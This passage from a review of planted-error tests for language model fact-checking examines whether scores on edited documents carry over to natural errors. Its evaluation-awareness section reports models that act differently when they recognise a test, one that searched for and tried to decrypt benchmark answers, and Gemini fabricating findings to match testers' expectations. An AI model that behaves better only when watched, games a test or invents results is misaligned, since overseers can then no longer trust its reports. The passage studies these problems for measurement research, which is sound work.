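| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
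| Separate contradiction model, with Gemma 3 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Separate contradiction model, with Llama 3.3 | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The pipelines did better on both measures. The choice of language model doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.3 was also one of the judges and reached only −0.74 and −0.86 as a judge.

But the levels reflect how many facts have changed, and a pipeline calculates its mark by counting facts, so the test suits pipelines particularly well. The average RAGAS mark fell from about 1 for A0 to about 0.2 for A4, close to the one-fifth of facts that the procedure leaves unchanged. A judge may reasonably mark differently. A very strict judge might give full marks to A0 and zero to every version with a falsehood. It would never miss a falsehood, but its Pearson correlation would be only −0.71. Another judge might check only whether the answer names the right country. In the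 example about independence, it would give full marks to A0 through A3 and zero to A4, and its correlation would also be −0.71.

Those two imaginary judges would have a Kendall correlation of −0.63, weaker than that of any real judge, so the real judges distinguished between more of the levels. Some of the real judges also made plain mistakes. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, often marked down correct answers and deducted too little for false ones.

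The 500 answers also provide less information than 500 independent answers would, because A2, A3 and A4 repeat the falsehoods in A1. A grader that notices the wrong date in A1 will probably notice it in the other three. The test has equivalent mutants, too. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a long answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, whose underlying meaning the edits didn't change. A grader may be right to keep its mark the same on such an answer, but doing so will lower its correlation.

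## How models can spot the edit or the test instead of the falsehood

A software test gives the same result for a fault whether a tool inserted it or a programmer made it by accident. A language model reads the edited text and the tester's instructions, so it can find the right passage without knowing that the claim is false. The wording may look altered, or the model may guess what kind of error testers tend to plant. It may also recognise that it is being tested and read more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. None of this would help much with natural errors in daily use, so a detection rate that depends on it is misleading.

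### Traces in the wording

Suppose a tester changes Halden Tools' revenue from "50 million euros" to "70.0 million euros". Every other amount in the report is written without a decimal point, so a model could pick out the edited one without adding up the branches' revenue.

The clearest evidence that such traces matter comes from FEVER, a collection of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and then altered. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to classify the claims as supported, refuted or not enough information, without showing it any evidence. It classified 61.7% of them correctly, compared with the 33.3% it would have scored by giving every claim the same verdict. The leading system that also read the evidence scored only about 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

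To find out how BERT did it, they ranked two-word phrases by how strongly each one pointed to a verdict:

score = p(phrase and verdict) × log(p(verdict given the phrase) / p(verdict))

The logarithm is large when a phrase makes the verdict much more likely than usual. The first factor keeps rare phrases from topping the list. For refuted claims, the top phrase was "did not". Of the training claims that contained it, 83% were refuted, compared with about a fifth of all training claims. Annotators used "not" even though their software discouraged it, and substitutes such as "failed to" and "refused to" were just as revealing.

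BERT's training data included Wikipedia, so it might also have learned some of the answers there. Schuster and colleagues checked this by training another claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% when it started with random ones. Prior knowledge of this kind therefore explains only a small part of the result.

Their first fix was a new test set. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact, then combined all four, as in this example about the actor Tim Roth.

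| Claim | Evidence calls Roth English | Evidence calls Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a classifier that ignores the evidence scores exactly 50%. Knowing Roth's real nationality doesn't help. The full set has 956 pairs, and two people who labelled 285 of them agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time.

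The second repair changed the training by giving extra weight to claims in which a revealing phrase came with an unexpected verdict, until "did not" was hardly more common in refuted claims than in others. The next table shows how three systems that read the evidence performed on ordinary FEVER claims and on the new set. It leaves out claims without enough information.

| System | Ordinary claims | New set | Ordinary claims, re-weighted training | New set, re-weighted training |
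|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

All three systems dropped to within 9 points of chance. Difficult source material can't explain this, because the researchers built the set from pairs that NSMN had judged correctly. Re-weighting recovered only about 3 points and lowered the scores on ordinary claims, where the revealing phrases still helped predict the right answer.

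Later methods did somewhat better. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes using a second model, trained on the claims alone, to steer the main model towards whatever the claims can't explain. This raised the score on the new set by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the result as 66%, the best in its comparison, but the same system scored 84% on ordinary claims. Changing the test fixed the problem more reliably than changing the training. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later collection, VitaminC, which pairs nearly identically worded passages, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

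These classifiers had learned the revealing phrases from FEVER's labelled claims. A chatbot that reads an altered report for the first time has had no such training, so this weakness should matter less. It would return if a company trained an error detector on planted falsehoods and tested it on more falsehoods from the same source.

Real falsehoods also contain cues in their wording. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that the claims alone were enough to predict some of the verdicts in two collections of naturally occurring claims, although the problem was worse in FEVER. A cue is a problem for the test only if it is more common in planted falsehoods than in the errors the model will meet later, because the detection rate is then too high.

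A model can also spot an edit because the new wording is improbable. Language models estimate how likely each word is to come next, and a replacement from an unrelated subject is very unlikely. In the Halden report, "up 20%" is about as likely as "up 25%" to a reader who hasn't done the division, but "up a giraffe" stands out. Even plausible numbers can reveal an edit, as with the errors that Nusrat's checker could catch without arithmetic.

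### Guessing what the tester planted

A model can exploit testers' habits without finding anything odd in the wording. More than half of the inconsistencies in FIND are numeric, so a model that focuses on totals will do better there than its general reading ability would suggest. Every error in FLAWS undermines one of a paper's main claims, and the scoring ignores the model's reasons, so a model could earn some points by quoting the formulas and results those claims depend on.

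In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) describe a model that seems to have done little more than predict what kind of changes the testers would make. They planted three changes in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurdity (such as "supply chain" changed to "dolphin choir"). They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the changes in 60 of the papers.

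| Papers | How Gemini received them | Planted changes | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10 | A batch of seven and a batch of three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48 | Six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (3%) |

In the last group, Gemini reported no difficulty. It returned a table with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, but it had invented much of the content. Its findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers but closely resemble the absurdities the researchers had planted. In one paper, Gemini correctly located the phrase "volcano dance" but reported it as "disco dance".

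Parekh and colleagues conclude that Gemini inferred what kind of answer they expected and produced it. The paper doesn't reproduce the prompt, so Gemini may have picked up the style from the instructions rather than the documents. Parekh and colleagues tested only one model and ran each condition once.

The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. Gemini received links to the papers rather than their text, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. This is a serious possibility because the "large" batches had eight papers each, only one more than the batch of seven in which Gemini had found 15 of 21 changes. One more paper is unlikely to have caused the collapse, unless the batches accumulated in a single long conversation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can fabricate findings in the expected style than that larger batches cause it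 to do so.

The absurd changes were also repetitive. Thirty-seven of the 60 used the phrase "dolphin choir", so a model that noticed it in one paper could look for it in the next. In the two smaller groups of papers, Gemini found six of eight dolphin choirs and three of four other absurdities. These numbers are too small to show whether the repetition helped.

Guessing did not raise Gemini's detection rate here, because an invented squirrel matches nothing on the answer list. It would show up as false alarms instead. Guessing raises the detection rate when the tester plants errors predictably enough for a guess to hit the right passage, or when the scoring accepts loose matches. It can also lower the rate. A model that guesses the errors will be absurd may miss a reversed conclusion, and one that guesses there is a single error per document may stop after finding an error that was already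 there before the test.

### Recognising an evaluation

A model may also realize it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Nearly all the measurements below come from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it cheats when it has the chance. These tests don't measure how well a model finds errors in documents.

The 2025 paper "LLMs Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" used 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, the researchers gave models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one record of each kind, a model that scores 0.83 would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The models were classifying other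 people's conversations, which is a different task from noticing a test while taking it.

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, and a model that considers the possibility this often in tests may also do so in real use.

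Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower but measures a stronger effect. In 43% of its audit conversations, signals inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced what it did. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the influence.

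In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

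In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. All six models they studied did so when responding to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the right objective improved the scores substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them.

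The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and also stated that the test measured behaviour. If knowing the objective is what matters, document tests are unusual because their instructions usually state it, for example by telling the model to list the errors in a report.

Such a test therefore probably overstates how often the model would catch errors in most everyday uses. People who ask for a summary of the Halden report don't mention errors, and the model may copy "up 20%" into the summary even though it would have caught the mistake if asked to look for errors. The overestimate is smaller for a company that plans to use the same model as a proofreader, with the same instructions.

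A model that recognises a test can also look for the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web searching, and tried to find the answers online and decrypt the test's data. Many document tests would be easy to defeat this way. The papers in FLAWS are public, so a model with internet access could download the original, compare it with the altered copy and list every difference. It would find the planted errors without understanding them, but the same method would find no natural errors.

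### Testing without the document

The simplest control is to repeat Schuster and colleagues' experiment and remove the information a model should need. On FEVER claims that are either supported or refuted, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that a classifier called RoBERTa scored 92.2% with the evidence and 79.1% without it, a drop of only 13 points.

The tester can show a model the original sentence and the edited one, without the rest of the document, and ask which one was edited. On pairs such as "the southern branch was the larger" and "the northern branch was the larger", the model should be right half the time. If it scores much higher, it is detecting the edit from either the wording or its general knowledge. Using invented companies or very recent documents helps to tell which it is, because the model can't have learned the facts in training.

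Testers can also use the original documents to estimate how much a model gains from guessing. They give the model each unaltered paper, ask for the ten passages most likely to contain a serious error, and count how often these include the place where the planted error would have been. Any matches come from guessing or from a real weakness in the same passage. If a model picks that place in 15% of the original papers and 40% of the altered ones, a good part of its score doesn't depend on the edit.

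### Sham edits and naturalness screening

A sham edit tests whether a model reacts to the editing rather than to the falsehood. Suppose a tester prepares three sets of reports like the one from Halden Tools and records how often a model flags the chosen sentence in each report.

| What the tester did to the sentence | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Left it untouched | 5% |
| Made a sham edit | 20% |
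| Planted a falsehood | 75% |

The difference between 5% and 20% is a reaction to the editing alone. The model would presumably have flagged 20% of the falsehoods for the same reason, which leaves 80% that it could catch only by noticing that they were false. If the two reasons for flagging a sentence are independent, the corrected detection rate is:

(75% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 69%

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used sham edits to check whether an automatic grader responded to the content of research proposals or to their style. Its benchmark, Lit2Test, gives language models four related papers and asks for a research proposal, including the result that would prove it wrong. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then grades the proposals by comparing them in pairs.

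They took 20 proposals and damaged one part at a time: the link to the earlier papers, the chosen measurement, or the result that would refute the idea. When the damage was obvious, the grader preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons for each part, with every pair shown in both orders. They then made subtler damage and matched each case with a sham edit in a similar style. Their measure subtracts one preference from the other:

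adjusted preference = share of wins against damaged versions − share of wins against sham edits

The original version tied with the sham edits in all 40 comparisons for every part. Against the subtly damaged versions, the adjusted preference was 0.55 for the link to earlier papers, 0.78 for the measurement and 0.54 for the refuting result. A value of zero would mean that the grader could not tell damage from rewording.

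This is good evidence that rewording alone did not sway the grader. But the grader was instructed to declare a tie when two proposals were equivalent, and a proposal and its sham-edited copy are equivalent by design. A model searching a long document for errors has no such instruction and no original to compare against, so a sham edit might affect it more.

Sham edits are a fair control only if they are as noticeable as the planted falsehoods, so the researchers also screened both for naturalness. Eight of the 20 cases failed at first, and finding suitable replacement edits took four rounds. Two independent checks agreed on which part an edit had damaged in only 118 of 180 judgements.

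In a blind check of whether the edits were noticeable, 14 of 362 responses (3.9%) picked out one version as the edited one. Of those 14, 13 were right, so a few of the edits left traces. The low figure may partly reflect caution, because the check allowed "unknown" as an answer. Requiring a choice every time would give a clearer result, since anyone who saw no difference would be right about half the time.

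### Documents without a planted error

Every paper in the experiment by Parekh and colleagues contained exactly three planted changes, so a model could safely assume that something was wrong. Including unedited documents removes that certainty and shows how often a model raises false alarms. Someone has to check the alarms by hand, because some will point to real errors that were already in the document. Invented quotations are easier to catch, because a program can search the document for each passage the model quotes. This search would have caught the one about the telepathic squirrel.

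Untouched documents help less with evaluation awareness, because the request to find errors still reveals the purpose of the test. Testers can make the request look more like ordinary use. In one experiment described in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, typing mistakes and phrases such as "my teacher sent me this" greatly reduced models' suspicion. Testers can also give a model the same altered report in two separate conversations, asking for errors in one and a summary in the other. The difference between the two detection rates shows how much detection depends on the request. This measure is imperfect, because a model may notice a false figure and leave it out of the summary without comment.

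## Whether results on planted falsehoods carry over to natural errors

Suppose one model finds 60% of planted falsehoods and another finds 40%. If the scores carry over in absolute terms, the models will find about 60% and 40% of natural errors. If they carry over only in relative terms, the first model will still do better, but the two might find 15% and 10%. Relative scores are enough for a newspaper to choose between the two models, but to know how many of its mistakes a model will miss, it needs the scores to carry over in absolute terms.

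Several research teams have tested the same models on both planted and natural errors. Most found that the models scored much lower on the natural errors. The models' rankings changed less than their scores did, at least among models of very different ability.

### How far the scores fall

Newspapers publish corrections, which give the right answer for some of their natural errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei by type. The largest group, with 57 cases, was wrong names of people, places and organisations. In another 23, the writer had typed a word correctly by sound but picked the wrong characters for it. Some numbers were off by a power of ten, such as two tons instead of 20,000.

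They turned seven of these types into mutation operators, used them to make 1,100 altered texts from Nikkei articles, and added 100 unaltered ones. An operator replaced a word everywhere it occurred, which kept the text consistent. For the test on natural errors, they chose 147 of the published corrections that a simple word replacement could fix, so the planted and natural errors had much the same form.

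GPT-5.4 had to mark the wrong words in each text. Iwamoto and colleagues scored it on precision, the share of marked words that were wrong, and recall, which is another name for the detection rate. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score that lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by marking everything. On planted errors, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8%, which gives an F1 of 52.0%. On the real corrections, its F1 was 16.9%. When it had to pick out whole sentences instead of words, its F1 was 43.8% on planted errors and 10.6% on the real corrections.

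F1 also depends on how common errors are, because a text with more wrong words gives a model more chances to offset its false alarms with correct marks. The planted texts may have contained more wrong words each, because the operators replaced every occurrence, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If GPT-5.4 had still found 38.8% of the wrong words in the real articles, an F1 of 16.9% would mean that its precision had fallen to 11%. At the same rate of false alarms, wrong words would have to be about 30 times rarer in the real articles than in the planted texts. GPT-5.4 therefore very probably found a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

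One likely reason is that reporters and editors had already fixed the errors they noticed in the real articles, so only the ones they missed led to published corrections. Nobody had filtered the planted errors this way. A reporter who uses GPT-5.4 to check a first draft might therefore get a better result than 16.9%, because a first draft also contains the errors that editors usually catch.

Many corrections also depend on facts that a reader could not work out from the article, such as a company's capital being 35 million yen rather than 30 million. Iwamoto and colleagues labelled the planted errors by what a reader needs to detect them. Most required general knowledge as well as the surrounding text, and GPT-5.4 did much worse on these than on errors detectable from the text alone. The researchers did not label the real corrections, so it is unclear how much of the performance gap between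 planted and real errors comes from missing knowledge. They conclude that their planted errors are a first step and not a substitute for real corrections.

A test with image captions shows a similar gap, although no editor had filtered the natural errors. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images, including film stills, posters, charts and screenshots. Annotators corrected the captions with as few changes as possible, and each change marked a natural error. They found errors in 1,724 places.

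Wang and colleagues then planted new errors in the corrected captions, using two models in a loop:

1. Gemini-3-Flash changes several details in a caption, such as a colour or a number.
2. GPT-5.2 reads the caption without seeing the image and tries to find the changes.
3. Any change that GPT-5.2 finds drops out, and Gemini-3-Flash tries again with GPT-5.2's reasons as feedback.

After two rounds, the remaining errors should be ones that a model can find only by looking at the image. The loop made the errors harder to find. When GPT-5.2 could see the images, its F1 was 0.63 on errors that had not gone through the loop and 0.43 on errors that had gone through two rounds. A third round made no difference.

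Nearly every model still found the planted errors much more easily than the natural ones. The next table shows five of the results.

| Model | F1 on planted errors | F1 on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The gap between planted and natural errors is also large within each type of error, so the different mixes of types in the two sets explain little of it. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the planted colour errors and 7% of the natural ones. For numbers, it found 63% and 13%, and for text in the image, 86% and 26%.

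Part of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues averaged the scores. The model Seed2.0-pro has an overall recall of 0.12 on natural errors, but its recall is at least 0.14 for seven of the eight error types, so an average over all errors would probably be higher than 0.12. The overall score may instead be an average over captions that counts the 37% without a natural error as zero, which would explain the figures. Even if so, leaving those captions out would raise Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's F1 on natural errors only from 0.10 to about 0.16, a quarter of its score on planted errors.

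### Why a model's own mistakes are hard to find

The natural errors in the captions came from a model misreading the image, and other models may misread it in the same way. In one Mac screenshot, Gemini-3-Pro described a Safari icon that was not there. Most models failed to notice, probably because the icon is normally in that row of icons. A planted error, by contrast, replaces a correct detail with an incorrect one, and a model that sees the detail clearly in the image can notice the error.

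Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied this problem under tightly controlled conditions by trying to teach three small models to correct themselves while multiplying four-digit numbers or solving small Sudoku puzzles. They trained each model on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained injected errors. Each injected error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

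The researchers gave the model a solution that stopped just after an error and checked whether the model continued by saying there was a mistake. Some errors came from the injector. Others came from a twin of the model, which had started out identical but trained only on correct solutions. The twin's errors are a close substitute for the mistakes the model would make.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Twin's errors recognised |
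|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues checked whether the injector could make the same multiplication mistakes as the twins. They took 100 solutions in which a twin had made a mistake and had the injector produce 10,000 errors for the same step. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the twins' mistakes appeared among the injected errors, digit for digit. Gemma 3 recognised only 20% of its twin's mistakes even though the injector could produce 99% of them. They did not run this check for Sudoku, so the drop from 94% to 8% may partly reflect mistakes that the injector never made.

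Where the error occurs seems to be what matters. A pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will see that "6 × 7 = 54" is wrong but will accept "7 × 8 = 54". The injector put errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly. The twin made its errors at steps that were hard for it, which were probably hard for the model too. A tester can therefore plant exactly the errors that a model makes and still overestimate how often the model will recognise them in its own work.

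Recognising a mistake did not always lead to correcting it, either. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the injected multiplication errors but only 40% of the errors its twin had made. When it failed to correct one of the twin's errors, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

These models are far smaller than current chatbots, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The explanation also applies mainly to models that check their own work or that of a closely related model. A model that checks an accountant's report may not share the accountant's misunderstandings.

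Human and machine errors also differ in other ways. Iwamoto and colleagues looked for three types of mistake that people make when typing: choosing the wrong characters, getting a number wrong by a power of ten, and using the wrong unit or period. These made up 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections. Among 620 false answers in two collections of language model errors, they found only one such mistake. Mutation operators based on human corrections would therefore poorly imitate the errors in machine-written text.

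In *Mycelium*, a survey of tests for detecting language models' errors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify the tests by how the errors arise. Between natural and synthetic errors, they place semi-natural errors, which the model makes by itself but under conditions that make errors more likely. For example, the tester may ask a question and withhold the document that the model needs to answer it. The resulting errors are genuine, but the test overrepresents the kind that these conditions provoke.

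Belikova and Rykov argue that performance on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones, because synthetic errors reflect the procedure that created them. They did not test this, but the results for newspapers, captions and multiplication support it.

A scoring experiment by Belikova and Rykov shows why numbers from different tests are hard to compare. Several people had marked the errors in the same texts. Belikova and Rykov treated one person's marks as a model's answer and everything the others had marked as the correct answer. The average F1 was 0.07 when only identical passages counted as a match, and 0.75 when a marked passage only had to lie within a correct one. The drop from 52.0% to 16.9% is informative because Iwamoto and colleagues scored both sets in the same way. Comparing the 16.9% with GPT-5.4's 0.07 on captions would not show whether newspaper errors are easier to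 find.

### When natural errors are rare

Testers often put an error into half or more of the documents, whereas natural errors can be much rarer. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a detector when errors become rare. They studied false claims in peer reviews, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it actually contains. To train detectors, they had a language model rewrite sentences in real reviews to make them false.

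Lin and colleagues' best detector was a version of Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors in reviews for one machine-learning conference. They tested it on planted errors in reviews for another conference, and then on 1,161 unaltered reviews from that second conference. Two experts had compared the unaltered reviews with the papers, without help from any detector, and found false claims in 20 of them. In the next table, the share of sound reviews flagged in the planted test is calculated from the other published figures.

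| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews with an error | about 50% | 1.7% |
| Faulty reviews flagged (recall) | 85% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Sound reviews flagged | about 13% | 22% (252 of 1,141) |
| Precision | 87% | 7% |
| F1 | 86% | 14% |

The detector found every natural error, but its F1 fell from 86% to 14%, mostly because the errors were so rare. If it had flagged 85% of the faulty reviews and 13% of the sound ones, as it did in the planted test, it would have flagged 17 faulty reviews and about 145 sound ones, for a precision of around 10%. A precision measured on planted errors is therefore of little use unless the tester adjusts it for how common errors will be in practice.

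The perfect recall is based on only 20 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. These are also only the errors that the experts noticed, and the test counts any false claim they overlooked as sound. The newspaper test had the opposite bias, because the published corrections were for errors that editors had missed. Natural errors collected for a test can therefore be easier or harder to detect than those that occur in use, depending on how people found them.

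Training on planted errors improved recall only slightly. Without training, Qwen3-32B found 19 of the 20 natural errors and raised 337 false alarms. Training added one detection and reduced false alarms by 85. The untrained model's 95% recall on natural errors is surprising, because it had found only 61% of the planted ones. The natural errors in this sample may have been easier to notice.

The two tests may also have differed in ways unrelated to the errors. GPT-OSS-120B, another untrained model, flagged about 80% of the sound reviews in the planted test but 33% in the test on natural errors. Both sets of sound reviews came from people, so the rates should have been similar.

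Claude Opus 4.7, also without special training, found 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms. A journal editor would probably prefer it to the trained detector, whose flags were wrong more than nine times out of ten. Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a first filter, which would leave a person or a stronger model with 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161. Some of the detector's false alarms were understandable, because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims from the paper under review and the detector treated these as the reviewers' own.

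In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training on planted errors made two models better at finding new planted errors. On errors collected by other researchers, the models improved on Chinese text but became worse on English text and on records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps).

### Do the rankings carry over?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors in captions are much easier to find than natural ones, but argue that planted errors can still show which models are better. As evidence, they report a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.856 between the models' F1 scores on the two sets, where 1 would mean that the models come in the same order on both. Recalculating it from the rounded scores of the 14 models, one of which appears in two versions, gives 0.87.

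This high figure comes largely from the difference between weak and strong models. The weakest model, Mimo-v2-pro, had an F1 of 0.03 on planted errors and 0.01 on natural ones, so even a rough test would rank it below Gemini. Among the seven models that did best on natural errors, the correlation is only 0.37. Seed2.0-pro, for example, came third of these seven on natural errors and sixth on planted ones. Their scores on natural errors all lie between 0.08 and 0.13, so chance could account for much of the disagreement between the two rankings. But buyers usually have to choose among models this close, and planted errors are of little help in doing so.

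Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest exception. It tied with GPT-5.4 on natural errors, at 0.07, but scored 0.09 on planted errors against GPT-5.4's 0.45. Without Claude, the rank correlation rises to 0.91. Claude could probably find planted errors. For text that appears in the image, it found 30% of the natural errors, slightly more than GPT-5.4, but only 10% of the planted ones, while every other strong model found a larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones. Something may have gone wrong in the planted test. For example, the models had to copy out the whole caption and tag the errors, and an answer in the wrong format could have scored badly.

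The loop may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5.2 removed the planted errors it could detect from the text alone, which could lower its own score and that of the closely related GPT-5.4, as with the filter in FLAWS.

Qiu and colleagues ranked 14 models, from a small version of Llama to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on planted and natural errors. They planted errors in Wikipedia passages, in answers to factual questions and in the records of AI agents. For natural errors, they used 400 texts and 693 agent records from earlier collections. The next table shows the rank correlations between the models' scores on the two kinds of error.

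| Material | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Chinese text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| English agent records | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, with half credit for "uncertain". The ranking of models by accuracy carried over well for text. For agent records, the correlation was 0.44, which is not statistically significant with 14 models. When models are ranked by recall instead, the correlation is higher for agent records than for English text. Two testers who each used only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions about where planted errors are useful.

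Neither team restricted its comparison to models of similar general ability, so a general knowledge test might have ranked the models about as well as the planted errors did. Qiu and colleagues found that models that described people and places more accurately were also better at locating planted errors in Chinese text (rank correlation 0.74). They suspect that both tasks draw on the same factual knowledge.

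A comparison of two methods can avoid some of this problem. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that language models make when they turn a business problem into equations and code, such as writing "at most two" where the problem requires exactly two. The team built one detector that checks everything in a single pass and another that divides the work among specialists. The detector with specialists did better both on 1,266 examples with planted errors and on 6,292 examples written by language models. This is encouraging, but with only two detectors, the rankings would agree half the time by chance.

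### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM, proposed the method, called error seeding, in the early 1970s. It works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing tagged fish and seeing what share of them turn up in the next catch. The tester plants *S* errors and looks for errors of any kind. If the search finds *s* planted and *n* natural errors, the estimated number of natural errors is:

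N = nS/s

For example, suppose a tester plants 50 falsehoods in a set of reports, and a model finds 30 of them (60%) along with 12 natural errors. If the model also found 60% of the natural errors, the reports contained 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them, so eight remain undetected.

The formula works only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the model finds 60% of planted falsehoods but only 20% of natural errors, and the reports contain 60 natural errors. It then finds 12 of them, exactly as before, and the tester again estimates a total of 20. The tester believes that eight errors remain when there are 48. Nothing in the counts reveals the mistake, because they are the same in both cases. In general, the size of the error depends on the ratio of the two detection rates:

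estimated number = true number × (detection rate for natural errors / detection rate for planted errors)

The rates in this example are invented, but real ones can differ by a similar factor. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* reports detection rates of 70 to 90% for planted errors that a model had to judge and 43.7% for natural ones. Where a planted error changed the database query, the researchers had the model rewrite its answer to fit the faulty result, so that a mismatch between the two would not reveal the error. If a tester assumed a detection rate of 80% based on planted errors, they would catch about 44 of 100 natural errors and estimate that there were about 55 in total. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate for natural errors alongside the one for planted errors.

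The same arithmetic applies to FIND, where GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and about 1.4 natural ones per document. Mills's formula gives a total of just over two natural inconsistencies per document. If GPT-5's detection rate for natural inconsistencies were only a third of its rate for planted ones, as in the invented example, the total would be more than six.

If natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, as they were for newspapers and captions, the formula underestimates the number of natural errors, and a tester can treat the estimate as a minimum. For the peer reviews, however, the estimate would have been too high. The untrained Qwen3-32B found 61% of the planted errors and 19 of the 20 natural ones, so the formula would have given an estimate of 31. False alarms also raise the estimate. If a tester had counted all 337 of that model's false alarms as natural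 errors, the estimate would have been nearly 600.

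## What noticing a planted falsehood says about a model's truthfulness

A model that found natural errors as often as planted ones would be good at proofreading, but its own statements might still be unreliable. Their reliability depends on several properties that are easy to confuse.

### Truthfulness, honesty, faithfulness and error detection

A model is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what it believes. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so a practical substitute is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions in separate conversations. A model is faithful to a source if it reports what the source says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also calls a model faithful if it departs from the source and says so. Error detection is the ability to find statements that are false or contradict each other.

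Suppose a tester changes the revenue increase in the Halden Tools report from 25% to 20%. A model that checks the figure but divides by the wrong number may believe the 20% and repeat it, in which case it is honest and faithful to the report but not truthful. If a model summarizes the altered report and writes "revenue rose by 25%", it is truthful about the company but unfaithful to the report. A model that finds every wrong percentage in other people's reports may still invent a revenue figure for a company it knows nothing about.

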